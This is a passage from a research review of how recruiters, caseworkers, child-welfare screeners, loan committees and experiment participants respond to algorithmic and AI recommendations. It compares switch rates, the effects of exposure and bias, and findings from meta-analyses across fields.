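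The gap was clearer on a ten-point scale that also factored in recruiters' confidence in each decision, but its statistical significance was still borderline (p = 0.06 or 0.05, depending on the statistical adjustment). The weaker AI may therefore have made recruiters more confident when they were right without changing many of their choices.

Retellings of the study can exaggerate the result. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a book in which Ethan Mollick writes that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with no AI. In Dell'Acqua's estimates, the recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better, although the difference could be due to chance.

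### Biased recommendations

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would correct an AI that favoured applicants of one race. Its 528 participants were members of the US public, recruited online. Most had some experience of hiring or managing people, but the researchers did not specifically select professional recruiters.

In each trial, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male applicants for an interview. Two applicants were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four had similar qualifications. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers excluded trials in which participants chose him. In the remaining trials, participants therefore chose either two White applicants and one non-White applicant or the reverse.

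The first trial had no recommendations, and the other three came in random order. In one of these the AI favoured neither group, in another it favoured one group moderately, and in the remaining one it recommended both applicants from one group and none from the other. The table shows how the most biased recommendations changed participants' choices. Agreement means that most of the chosen applicants came from the favoured group.

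| Job | Group the AI favoured | Agreement without AI | Agreement with AI | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-status | White | 49.3% | 90.4% | 0.81 |
| High-status | Non-White | 50.7% | 90.7% | 0.81 |
| Low-status | White | 41.4% | 84.8% | 0.74 |
| Low-status | Non-White | 58.6% | 86.2% | 0.67 |

Participants always made the unaided decision first, so practice could explain part of the change. But the trial in which the AI favoured neither group came in random order with the others, so it can serve as an alternative baseline. Switch rates measured against that baseline were also between 0.67 and 0.81.

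These rates are far higher than the 0.45 for Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who had a more accurate AI. One likely reason is that the applicants were equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the recommendation. They also had to decide quickly and received the same pay whatever they chose. Wilson and colleagues show that a biased AI can determine who gets an interview when applicants are otherwise hard to tell apart. Their experiment doesn't show whether people would choose a weak applicant over a strong one because an AI recommended him.

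Even participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor were much less likely to choose mostly White applicants for high-status jobs when the AI favoured the other group. Participants gave these ratings after the trials, so they may not have realised how much the AI had influenced them.

Before the trials, some participants took an implicit association test, which measured how quickly they linked racial groups with high or low status. Employers use such tests in training on unconscious bias. Taking the test beforehand appeared to shift choices by about 13% towards applicants who did not fit the stereotype for the job, although none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The researchers did not report that the test made people less responsive to the AI, so such training could reduce a recruiter's own bias without stopping her from following biased recommendations.

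### Recruiters deciding after AI-led interviews

AI can also influence hiring without recommending anyone. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment firm to test a voice agent that interviewed applicants. The experiment covered 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). The researchers randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, the AI interviewer or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then evaluated each applicant's interview and standardised test and decided whom to hire.

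AI-led interviews resulted in 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work, and 17% more applicants who were hired and still in the job after 30 days. Workers hired after AI-led interviews therefore stayed through the first month at about the same rate as those interviewed by a human. If recruiters had lowered their standards after AI-led interviews, more of these workers might have left early.

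The recruiters made different decisions because they had different interviews to judge. The AI may have drawn out better information, or applicants may have performed better with it. Recruiters may also have judged applicants more generously after an AI-led interview. The AI gave recruiters no recommendation to follow or override, so a switch rate can't be calculated. A later version of the paper by Jabarian and Henkel describes the voice agents as a technology for collecting information, which is more accurate than calling them a decision aid.

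The recruiters don't seem to have saved effort by leaving the interviews to AI. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that they took about twice as long to review AI-led interviews as human-led ones. They may have examined the applicants more closely, or the AI's notes may just have been harder to use.

### What recruiters can learn from their hires

Raji and Liu's trust formula requires people to discover the algorithm's mistakes, and recruiters rarely can. The managers in Hoffman and colleagues' study hired about 19% of the applicants in an average pool, so they never found out whether the test was right about the other 81%. They generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they may not have learned much about them either.

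The feedback recruiters do get is one-sided. If a recruiter hires a green applicant who leaves after a week, she may well hear about it. While she follows the test, the only mistakes she sees are applicants it rated too highly. If she overrules the test and hires a yellow applicant who stays for a year, she may think she was right, although the green applicant she passed over might have stayed for two.

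Most of the theories of reliance therefore predict that responsiveness in hiring will change little with experience:

- **Exposure.** Responsiveness should stay the same in a firm that tests every applicant.
- **Trust.** In the firms that Hoffman and colleagues studied, one worker in six left within a month. If a manager counted each of these as a mistake by the test, she would see mistakes in about 3% of all cases. With a slope of 0.6, her responsiveness would fall by only 0.02.
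- **Costly attention.** The average pool had 260 applicants, too many to examine closely, so managers should rely on the test from the beginning.
- **Penalty for overruling.** Nobody blames a recruiter for rejecting a strong applicant whom the firm never sees at work, but she may have to explain why she hired a red who failed. She should therefore follow advice to reject more readily than advice to hire, however long she has used the test.

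The capacity formula is hard to apply to applicant rankings, because they don't create more work when more applicants score well. A manager with five jobs to fill still hires five people whether the pool has 10 applicants rated green or 100.

De Véricourt and Gurkan's model of incomplete feedback allows for larger changes. Like the doctor in their model, a recruiter could lose confidence in a good test if few applicants are suitable, or become convinced that a poor test is good if most are. But it takes months to learn from each hire, so her opinion would change far more slowly than the doctor's.

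### Signs of change with experience

Dell'Acqua's recruiters judged 32 applications with recommendations and no feedback. The switch rate for the perfect AI was 0.46 in both the first 16 applications and the last 16. If recruiters had formed a habit of following recommendations as they saw more of them, the rate should have risen, although the task was designed to take only an hour and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate change. The accuracy that recruiters gained from the weakest AI was also about the same in both halves, at 3.3 and 3.1 percentage points, although Dell'Acqua writes in the abstract that they learned to work with it better.

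Recruiters who had used AI advice at work before the experiment seemed less responsive to it. With the perfect AI, their switch rate was 0.29, compared with 0.51 for the rest. The exposure formula predicts the opposite, but the gap could be due to chance. These recruiters may also differ from the rest in other ways, or may have learned to distrust AI by using worse tools.

The data released by Wilson and colleagues would allow a more direct test of the exposure formula. Each participant saw the most biased recommendations in the second, third or fourth trial, chosen at random. The share of earlier trials with recommendations was therefore zero, one half or two thirds. If the formula is right, participants who saw these recommendations in the second trial should have followed them least. Such a result would show that responsiveness can change within minutes, but not that the change lasts.

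Only the study by Hoffman and colleagues covers managers' ordinary work over many months. The test's effect on how long workers stayed appeared to grow after the test was introduced, and the researchers suggest that managers may have needed time to learn how to use it. But the later estimates are based on few locations, and the firms did not test every applicant at first, so the effect could have grown because more applicants were tested.

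The firms' records could show more directly whether each manager's exception rate rose or fell from month to month. But a fall could mean either that managers follow the test more or that their own judgments have moved closer to its results. To distinguish the two, a firm would also need to hide the test's colour ratings for some randomly chosen vacancies.

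## What do caseworkers and loan officers do with algorithmic advice?

Caseworkers and loan officers sometimes act on algorithmic advice, but they may also never open it. Their response depends a lot on whether they have to look at the advice and whether anyone asks them to justify overruling it. In one Swiss trial, caseworkers made the same choices for jobseekers whether or not they could see predictions. In Colombia, loan committees changed their behaviour before they saw a score.

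### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county began showing these workers a risk score from 1 to 20. The algorithm behind the score uses the family's records with child welfare, the courts and other public services to predict whether a child will be placed outside the home or reported again. If the score for placement is 18 or higher, the screen labels the investigation "mandatory", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without one.

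For a time, a software fault fed the algorithm wrong data, often zeros instead of the true values. Some families therefore received wrong scores, though the errors were usually small. Researchers could not ethically introduce such errors into real child abuse cases, so the fault offered a rare chance to see whether workers would follow wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. They left out calls that the law required the county to investigate.

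| Cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Correct score called for a mandatory label, before the tool | 58% |
| Correct score called for a mandatory label, after the tool | 71% |
| Screen showed the label | 66% |
| Screen showed the label by mistake | 57% |

The county investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it introduced the tool, probably because its staff could not handle more. But the workers shifted their investigations towards families with high scores. If the label counts as a recommendation to investigate, the rise from 58% to 71% gives a switch rate of 0.31. That figure compares two periods, so other changes could have contributed to the rise, although De-Arteaga and colleagues knew of none in policy or in the types of calls at the time.

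It is less clear that the label caused the rise. Among cases that should have been labelled, workers investigated about the same share whatever score the screen showed, even when it was more than 12 points too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that workers recognised these high-risk families from other information, including the county's records, which were still correct. But if workers treated unlabelled cases like labelled ones, seeing the label cannot explain why they investigated more of both than before.

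The workers may have learned from the tool which parts of a family's history to take seriously, and then used that knowledge even when the score was wrong. The families with wrong scores may also have differed from the rest, since a false zero can only lower a count for a family that has a history.

Workers were less likely to investigate when the label was a mistake, so they seem to have caught some of the errors. But they still investigated 57% of the mistakenly labeled calls, which is above the average for all calls, and nobody knows how many they would have investigated without the label. If they would have investigated half, they followed the mistaken advice in about 14% of the remaining cases.

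Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of cases whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. Scores that were too high made little difference to the investigation rate, except at the top of the scale. One possible reason is that an alarming phone call can show that a score is too low, but an unremarkable call doesn't prove that it is too high.

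These workers had learned to judge calls without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would be as good at spotting its mistakes, but their data can't answer this. The higher rate of investigation for high-risk families lasted until the data end in December 2017, so there is no sign that workers stopped responding to the tool in its first 17 months. The need for a supervisor's approval may have helped sustain the response.

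### Better decisions without following the score

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar tool in a randomised trial in a large Colorado county. Every weekday morning, teams of about five social workers met to decide which reported families to investigate. The tool used past records to predict whether a child would enter foster care within two years, and workers were free to ignore it. It did not use the new allegation, which the team had just read out.

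The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months. The team could look up the score for randomly chosen households. The county encouraged this but didn't require it, and trained the workers not to rely on the score alone. State law requires an investigation of any clear allegation of sexual abuse, whatever the child's history. A child with a long history should not be investigated if the new allegation doesn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

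Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available, but they didn't simply follow it. They investigated about 30% of cases with or without the tool. Without it, they were about as likely to investigate children with high scores as children with low ones, and this hardly changed when they could see the scores. If a high score counts as a recommendation to investigate, the switch rate was therefore close to zero. An earlier draft reported that investigations shifted slightly away from high-scoring children, but the shift disappeared when the researchers excluded 544 children whose teams had not used the tool.

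Nevertheless, the children seem to have benefited. Those whose teams had access to the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046).

Some evidence suggests that this happened because the teams chose better. Investigators found injuries in 11% of the children they visited when the team had access to the tool, compared with 6% when it did not. The children whom teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm afterwards, although that result was borderline. In their notes, teams with the tool more often mentioned siblings, custody and whether a problem was new.

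Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams from having to summarise a family's history and let them focus more on what had changed. They also point out that a high score is a poor guide to who needs another visit. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had already been investigated in the previous year. They can't rule out that seeing any number on the screen would have reminded workers to consider the family's past.

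The estimated benefit is large for such a subtle change. Suppose the tool changed the decision for one child in ten, adding as many investigations as it removed. For the average harm index to fall by 0.05 standard deviations, each new investigation would have to reduce harm by a full standard deviation more than the one it replaced. Children who went into foster care during the trial had an index only 0.46 higher than the others.

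Much of the benefit also comes from a few children with many hospital visits. The tool reduced the share of children in the worst 1% of the index from about 1.5% to 0.6%. If the two groups were the same size, that would be roughly 35 children without the tool and 14 with it. Even if the effect is real, it may well be smaller than the estimate.

Raji and Liu's decision rule leaves out this kind of influence, as it does the physicians' partial changes of plan in the sepsis experiment. A Colorado team might look at a low score, think harder about the allegation and decide to investigate after all. The score would have changed the decision, but a study of agreement would record a switch away from the score's recommendation.

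The trial found no clear sign that workers changed with experience. The reduction in harm was similar in the first three quarters of the trial and vanished in the last, perhaps only because the hospital records ended soon afterwards. If teams had learned from the tool and made better decisions for the control group too, the benefit should have shrunk earlier. The estimates for each quarter are too imprecise to rule out such learning, as are the tests for spillover between cases on the same day.

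### Advice and stereotypes

The score seemed to change decisions about one group in Colorado, Black children with below-average risk scores. Without the tool, teams were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate these children than other children with similar scores. With the tool, the two rates were about the same. The trial included only about 170 Black children, so the size of the change is very uncertain. The low scores may have led workers to question an assumption about these families.

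People might instead follow advice only when it confirms what they already assume. Dutch researchers tested this by showing participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. They followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than a human expert's.

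The pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the experiment with civil servants, shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefits fraud. The scandal may have made officials unusually alert to discrimination, so the experiment doesn't show how they would normally behave. There is also little direct evidence that civil servants follow advice selectively.

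If people follow advice selectively, an average switch rate can hide it. Suppose an official adopts 40% of unfavourable recommendations about one group and 10% about another. If both groups receive the same number of these recommendations, the average switch rate is 25%. The official's decisions would be unequal even if the algorithm treated both groups alike.

### Swiss caseworkers who ignored the predictions

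Caseworkers in Swiss employment offices can send jobseekers on courses or to temporary employment schemes, and jobseekers who refuse lose benefits. In 2005, the Swiss government tried out a system that predicted which programme would most help each jobseeker find work. For each type of programme, and for waiting, the system estimated how many of the next 12 months the person would spend in stable employment. In one example, the estimates were 6.7 months for no programme, 6.1 for computer training and 2.7 for a course in job-search skills.

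Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2009), in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*, randomly gave 146 caseworkers access to the predictions and withheld it from 137 others. They randomised caseworkers rather than clients because a caseworker who saw predictions for only some clients might apply the same patterns to the rest. The system made predictions for the control group's clients but kept them hidden, so the researchers could compare agreement with the predictions in the two groups.

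The first choice within 90 days matched the system's top recommendation for 12% of jobseekers in both groups. It matched any of the options the system rated among the best for 29%, again in both groups. The switch rate was therefore zero, even though caseworkers would have had to change most of their decisions to follow the system.

One reason is that caseworkers often didn't look at the predictions. They viewed them for only 37% of the jobseekers in the group with access, and 21 caseworkers never opened any.

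That doesn't fully explain the result. Suppose caseworkers had adopted the top recommendation in a fifth of the cases where they saw it and disagreed, as physicians did with a single recommendation in the sepsis experiment. Agreement would then have risen from 12% to about 18%. Behncke and colleagues also used the random assignment to account for caseworkers choosing when to look at a prediction, and found that viewing one had no consistent effect on the choice of programme.

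Caseworkers had little reason to follow the advice. They were free to choose any programme, earned nothing by agreeing with the system and faced no consequences for ignoring it. The system was designed to maximise months of stable employment, but many caseworkers had other priorities. When asked about their main goal for low-skilled clients, about 40% said it was to improve the person's situation and only 25% said a quick return to work. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that reforms made through software can fail when the staff who must carry them out disagree with their goals.

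Some caseworkers may also have feared for their autonomy. The Swiss caseworkers knew their system was a pilot, and its success might have led to a national system that gave them less freedom. Canada had abandoned a comparable system partly because staff thought it threatened their jobs.

The caseworkers may also have had good reasons to disagree. The system was trained on data about people who registered as unemployed between 2001 and 2003, did not account for programme costs, and had no information on a client's motivation or a course's waiting list. Because the predictions didn't change caseworkers' choices, the trial can't show whether following them would have helped anyone. Behncke and colleagues suggest paying caseworkers to follow the advice during a pilot. This could show whether the advice is good, but it would tell us little about how caseworkers respond when they aren't paid to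 follow it.

An American system avoids the problem by not letting caseworkers choose whom to refer. It ranks people who claim unemployment benefit by their risk of using up their entitlement, then refers them to job-search services in that order until the places run out. Behncke and colleagues cite a randomised evaluation in Kentucky in which this shortened the time on benefits by 2.2 weeks. Because the rules required referrals to follow the predictions, this result is not evidence that caseworkers would have responded to the same predictions as advice.

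Over the roughly seven months of the Swiss trial, caseworkers looked at the predictions less and less often, and they made little use of the fortnightly updates. This was a decline in interest rather than in influence, since there is no sign that the advice affected their choices even at the beginning. It also reveals a problem with Raji and Liu's exposure formula, which treats the share of cases with a recommendation as outside a person's control. When people can choose whether to look, those who value the advice will see more of it. A study comparing frequent and infrequent users could then find that frequent users are more responsive, even if exposure had no effect on anyone.

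### Advice that officers could not identify

*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) describes a later trial in which the Swiss migration authority received a recommendation for every case when assigning refugees to cantons between January 2020 and June 2023. For a random half of cases, an algorithm recommended a canton to maximise expected employment across all of them. For the other half, the system recommended a canton at random. Both kinds of recommendation respected the same quotas for spreading nationalities across the country, and the placement officers didn't know which kind they were seeing.

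The algorithm's recommendations led to higher employment, so officers must have followed at least some of them. Unlike the caseworkers of 2005, the officers could not tell which recommendations came from a prediction of employment, so they could not reject them for that reason. The comparison therefore measures the value of better recommendations in a system where officers already received recommendations of some kind.

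It doesn't give a switch rate, because officers never chose a canton without a suggestion. Mixing algorithmic and random recommendations could also affect how officers respond as they gain experience. If they learn to trust recommendations by seeing how well refugees do, they would trust the mixture less than the algorithm alone.

### Loan committees that expected a score

BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to small businesses, let researchers test whether people respond to a score before they see it. At each branch, a committee reviews loan applications. It includes the branch manager and the loan officer who visited the borrower. If the members can't reach a decision, they refer the application to a regional manager or send the officer back for more information. Both take up the bank's time, but the committee's bonus depends on how many loans the branch issues and how well borrowers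 repay them, regardless of who approved the loans. A committee therefore loses little by leaving a difficult case undecided.

Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, tested a score that a bank had developed to predict the risk of default, using only information already in the loan application. The test ran for four months in eight branches, with applications randomly divided into three groups. In the first group, the loan committee decided without a score. In the second, it saw the score from the beginning. In the third, it made a provisional decision, then saw the score and could change its mind.

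The table shows how often committees in the first and third groups reached a decision themselves, calculated by adding the estimated effects to the rate for the group without a score.

| What the committee knew | Applications decided |
|---|---|
| No score, and none coming | 89.0% |
| A score was coming but had not yet appeared | 92.9% |
| The score had appeared | 94.2% |

Three-quarters of the increase came before the committee saw the score. At that point, members had the same information as for applications without a score, so expecting a score seems to have been enough to change what they did.

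Trials usually assume that advice a person will receive later does not affect what she decides now. Raji and Liu's model also assumes this, since a person who has not seen a recommendation keeps her default decision. At BancaMia, however, a committee that was waiting for a score behaved differently from one that would never get it, so its provisional decision was not its default decision. A researcher who treated the provisional decision as the default would conclude that the score raised the decision rate by 1.3 percentage points, when the full effect was 5.2.

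The same problem could affect experiments in which participants first give their own answer and then see the advice, such as the one with trainee teachers. If participants think harder because they know an AI's prediction will follow, their first answers will be better than they would have been without the AI, and the experiment will miss part of the tool's effect. The problem could also occur when a hospital tells doctors that they will start using a tool next month, because some may change how they work before it arrives.

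Paravisini and Schoar argue that the score gave committee members a stronger incentive to use what they already knew. The score did not affect their pay, but it would soon give everyone, including their superiors, a simple measure of the borrower's risk. Members may have wanted to look competent when compared with the score, or felt safer making a decision that it might later help to justify. The second explanation resembles McLaughlin and Spiess's account of blame, except that here the effect begins before members see the score.

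Another possible explanation is that the first decision in the third group was only provisional, and people may find it easier to commit to a decision they can still change. The committees almost never changed it, which suggests that they took it seriously, though they may also have been reluctant to reverse themselves in front of colleagues. A fourth group that made a provisional decision with no score to follow would have separated the effect of expecting a score from the effect of being asked twice.

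The experiment doesn't provide a switch rate, because the score came without a recommendation to approve or reject the loan and the main outcome was whether the committee made a decision at all. The scores had no detectable effect on the number of loans issued or their average size. Committees in the groups with scores spent about 16% longer on each application and made more of the decisions that would otherwise have gone to regional managers. In a separate comparison with similar branches outside the trial, fewer borrowers defaulted in the branches that had introduced scores.

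In the first month, committees were 8 percentage points more likely to reach a decision on applications with a score than on those without one. By the third month the difference had disappeared, and by the fourth, committees were also deciding more of the applications without a score. Paravisini and Schoar believe committee members had learned to work out the score from the application file.

That explanation doesn't fit well with their main finding. If committees decided more cases because other people would see the score, their guessing it privately should not have had the same effect. The members may instead have become used to settling difficult cases themselves. Either way, the scores probably also affected how committees handled applications that didn't have one.

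## Does responsiveness found in one setting predict responsiveness in another?

People in medicine, education, hiring and public services all change some decisions when they see a recommendation, but the share they change varies widely. The switch rates in the earlier sections range from zero among the Swiss caseworkers to 0.81 among people choosing job applicants with a biased AI. Much of this variation is within fields. In hiring, first-time employers on a freelancing website had a switch rate of 0.05, and professional recruiters with a perfect AI had one of 0.45. Some of the spread comes from differences in how researchers measured these rates. Even so, we can predict little about how far people will follow a tool from knowing that it is for hiring.

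### Four meanings of "it generalises"

Raji and Liu write that the factors behind responsiveness apply beyond criminal justice. This claim could mean four things, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| People respond to recommendations in every field | In each field, one sound experiment that compares decisions with the recommendation shown and hidden |
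| Exposure changes responsiveness in the same direction everywhere | Experiments in several fields that vary exposure and define it in the same way |
| Responsiveness is about the same size everywhere | Switch rates from many settings, measured at similar exposure, that differ little |
| The same mechanism is at work everywhere | Experiments in several fields that vary one supposed cause, such as the number of errors, and keep the rest constant |

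Raji and Liu's statement is about mechanism, which is the hardest of these to establish. Suppose hospital doctors and school counsellors both follow a tool less often after a year. The doctors may have lost trust after many false alarms, while the counsellors may have run out of time to see every flagged student. Responsiveness fell in both places, but a more accurate tool would restore it only in the hospital.

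Running one experiment on several tasks is more informative than comparing a hospital study with a school study. Such a comparison can't settle these questions because the two studies usually differ in the people, the tool and the measure of response as well as the field.

### The same experiment on bail and loans

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, ran bail and loan versions of an experiment with members of the American public recruited online. In the bail version, 1,156 participants estimated the probability that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. In the loan version, 732 participants estimated the probability that a borrower would default. Each participant read 40 short profiles of real people and earned more for accurate estimates.

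Some participants worked alone, and the others saw an algorithm's prediction in one of five formats. Green and Chen measured each format's gain on a scale where 0 means participants did no better than those working alone and 1 means they did as well as the algorithm. The table shows three of the formats.

| How participants saw the prediction | Gain on bail | Gain on loans |
|---|---|---|
| As a number next to the profile | 0.46 | 0.68 |
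| After making their own estimate, which they could then revise | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| As a number, with the true outcome revealed after each estimate | 0.01 | 0.33 |

The formats that worked best for bail also worked best for loans, and the gains in the two settings had a correlation of 0.96 across all five formats. The bail results were a poorer guide to the size of the gains for loans, which they would have underestimated by 0.2 to 0.3 for each format in the table. Gain measures accuracy, so it reflects responsiveness only indirectly, although participants tended to score higher in the formats where they copied the algorithm's number more often.

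Green and Chen also tested whether participants relied on the algorithm more when its predictions were better. They found no relationship in six of the ten combinations of five formats and two tasks. In three, all on bail, participants relied less on better predictions. Participants relied more on better predictions in only one combination, the loan task with an explanation of each prediction.

This was a harsh test, because Green and Chen scored each prediction against what the person later did. If an algorithm correctly gives ten borrowers a 10% risk of default and one of them defaults, its prediction for that borrower scores badly, even though participants could not have known which borrower would default. A fairer test would vary the algorithm's accuracy between participants, as Dell'Acqua did with recruiters.

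In the bail version, 42.9% of the first estimates by participants who learned the true outcomes matched the algorithm's number, but only 26.4% of their later ones did. Green and Chen traced the drop to a change in how participants used the scale. After seeing that a defendant either did or didn't break the rules, many began to answer 0% or 100%, which the algorithm rarely did. This change could easily be mistaken for the loss of trust in Raji and Liu's formula.

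The agreement between the two tasks shows that subject matter makes little difference to which format works best when everything else stays the same. But in real settings, most other things differ too. Judges and loan officers differ in their training, their workload and the consequences they face for mistakes, whereas these participants did the tasks at home, and their answers didn't send anyone to jail or lose anyone money.

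### Fake reviews and photographs of birds

Another experiment used the same screens, the same source of participants and equally accurate AI for three tasks, and got very different results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes two of the tasks in detail. The AI alone was right 73% of the time on both. Participants spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. Participants identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

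We can check these results against Raji and Liu's decision rule, in which responsiveness *J* is the same for good and bad recommendations. If *h* is the accuracy of people working alone and *a* is the accuracy of the AI, accuracy with the AI should be:

*h* + *J* × (*a* − *h*)

For the hotel reviews, 69 = 55 + *J* × 18, so *J* is about 0.78. If participants had been as responsive on the bird photographs, their accuracy would have fallen from 81% to about 75%, because the AI was less accurate than they were. Instead it rose to 90%. No value of *J* can produce this, since the rule always gives a result between the person's accuracy and the AI's. Participants must have adopted the good recommendations more often than the bad ones. They made 19 mistakes in every 100 bird photographs when working alone, and corrected at least nine of those mistakes with the AI.

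Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. It may also be easier to recognise the right bird once someone has named it than to recognise an honest review. Some participants saw descriptions of the AI's accuracy on each type of case, which could have helped them more with the birds. Whatever the reason, someone relying on the figure for one task would have predicted harm on another where the AI helped.

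### Tasks that seem objective

How people see a task also affects whether they want an algorithm's help with it. Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that people trust and rely on algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. In *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), they explain that consumers often expect algorithms to be worse at tasks that people approach with intuition or emotion.

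How objective a task seems can change. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, a summary of the research, describes a test of two Facebook adverts for dating advice from an algorithm. People clicked more often on the advert that described objective, quantifiable data as the best way to choose a date.

If professionals think the same way, two offices in one field could respond differently because one treats its work as measurement and the other as personal judgement. But clicking on an advert shows only interest in advice, and people who are interested may not follow it. Swiss caseworkers, for example, kept to their own choices even after choosing to open a prediction.

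### What the averages hide

Reviews have combined hundreds of experiments on people working with AI, but most of these reviews measure how well people perform or what they prefer, not how often they switch to a recommendation.

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers and extract the data. It reports 1,955 results from 420 papers. Effects are in standard deviations, so 0.5 means that people with AI did half a standard deviation better than the comparison.

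| | 2024 synthesis | 2026 synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Variation in the first comparison not due to chance | 93.8% | 92.9% |

The two syntheses have similar averages although they share almost no studies. The variation between results (last row) matters more to anyone who wants to apply them, because more than nine-tenths of it reflects real differences between experiments. If the 420 papers count about equally, the 2026 confidence interval (0.45 to 0.61) implies that their true effects have a standard deviation of roughly 0.8. If those effects also follow a bell curve, AI would have made people perform worse in about a quarter of the papers. A hospital that expected the average benefit could easily get twice as much or none.

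Both syntheses found that AI helped people more when it was better at the task than they were. This doesn't show that people were more responsive to better AI, because better AI would help more even if responsiveness were the same. Suppose people in every setting adopt half of the recommendations that contradict their own answers. An AI that is 20 percentage points more accurate than they are will raise their accuracy by 10 points, and one that is 4 points more accurate will raise it by 2.

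In the 2024 result, when the AI was better than people, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 on average. A fixed rate of switching can't explain that gain, so at least some of these people must have been selective about when to switch, as with the birds.

Neither explanations nor dividing the work between person and AI made a significant difference in the 2024 synthesis, but both were associated with larger benefits in the 2026 synthesis. The AI systems and the tasks had also changed between the two. Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) treat such findings as exploratory, because studies that provide explanations may differ from the rest in other ways.

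*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* comes closer to measuring responsiveness. It combines 346 results from people who made an estimate, saw advice and could then revise their estimate. On average, they moved 37% of the way towards the advice when its source was described neutrally, 32% when the description suggested low quality and 48% when it suggested high quality. No other factor independently predicted how far they moved. These averages cover many kinds of adviser, so they may not hold for algorithms. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment, for instance, closed only about 18% of the gap between their own estimates and the algorithm's.

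Syntheses of people's preferences vary just as much. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a slight average resistance to AI (−0.21 standard deviations). They argue that this resistance depends strongly on context, is changing fast and often results from how researchers study it. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) proposes a rule to explain the differences. According to MIT Sloan's summary, people prefer AI when they consider it more capable than humans and the task doesn't require attention to the individual, so they tend to welcome a sales forecast from AI. Many decisions about patients, students and jobseekers seem to require such attention. But someone who would rather have a human adviser may still follow an algorithm when they are shown no other advice.

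None of this reveals much about exposure. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 synthesis. In a typical study, participants attended one session and judged about 30 cases. Ten of the papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answers, and only three of those reported how people's use of the AI changed from case to case.

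### Errors that outlast the AI

In some experiments on simple tasks, some participants use an AI and others never do, and then both groups work without it. Comparing the groups measures what Wang and Baiocchi call the skilling effect, which the colonoscopy studies could not isolate.

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to imagine they were diagnosing a disease from images of tissue. Each image contained dark and light cells, and participants had to judge which colour was more common. An AI gave the right answer for 50 of 60 images and the wrong answer for the other ten, which all had the same 40/60 mix of colours.

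In an experiment with 199 people, those with the AI misjudged 35% of these ten images, compared with 6% for those without it. This implies a switch rate of about 0.31 for bad advice on a task that people could do well alone. Some people kept making the AI's mistake after it was turned off, with former users misjudging 18% of such images, compared with 5% for people who had never used it.

The carry-over was larger in the next experiment, although the task was almost the same. Participants who started with the AI had an error rate of 37% while using it and 33% after it was removed. Another group worked alone first, with an error rate of 7%. Their error rate rose to 37% when they received the AI's advice, so practising alone had not protected them.

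People also followed the bad advice more as the session went on. In both experiments, participants with the AI misjudged more of the last five misleading images than of the first five. Either tiredness or a habit that grows with the number of recommendations would explain this. Raji and Liu's exposure formula would not explain it, because every image came with a recommendation.

A single sentence in the instructions seems to have stopped the rise in errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), Vicente and Matute told one group of students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told another that 80% were correct, and gave a third no figure. Errors on the misleading images increased during the session only in the third group. Overall error rates with the AI were 13%, 20% and 29%, respectively.

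In a second experiment, with people recruited online, errors did not change significantly during the session, whether or not people were warned. Exposure can therefore affect errors in different directions in two versions of the same task from the same laboratory. The warning did reduce errors, both while people had the AI and after it was removed. In a third experiment, people who were warned still made more errors than people who had never had the AI.

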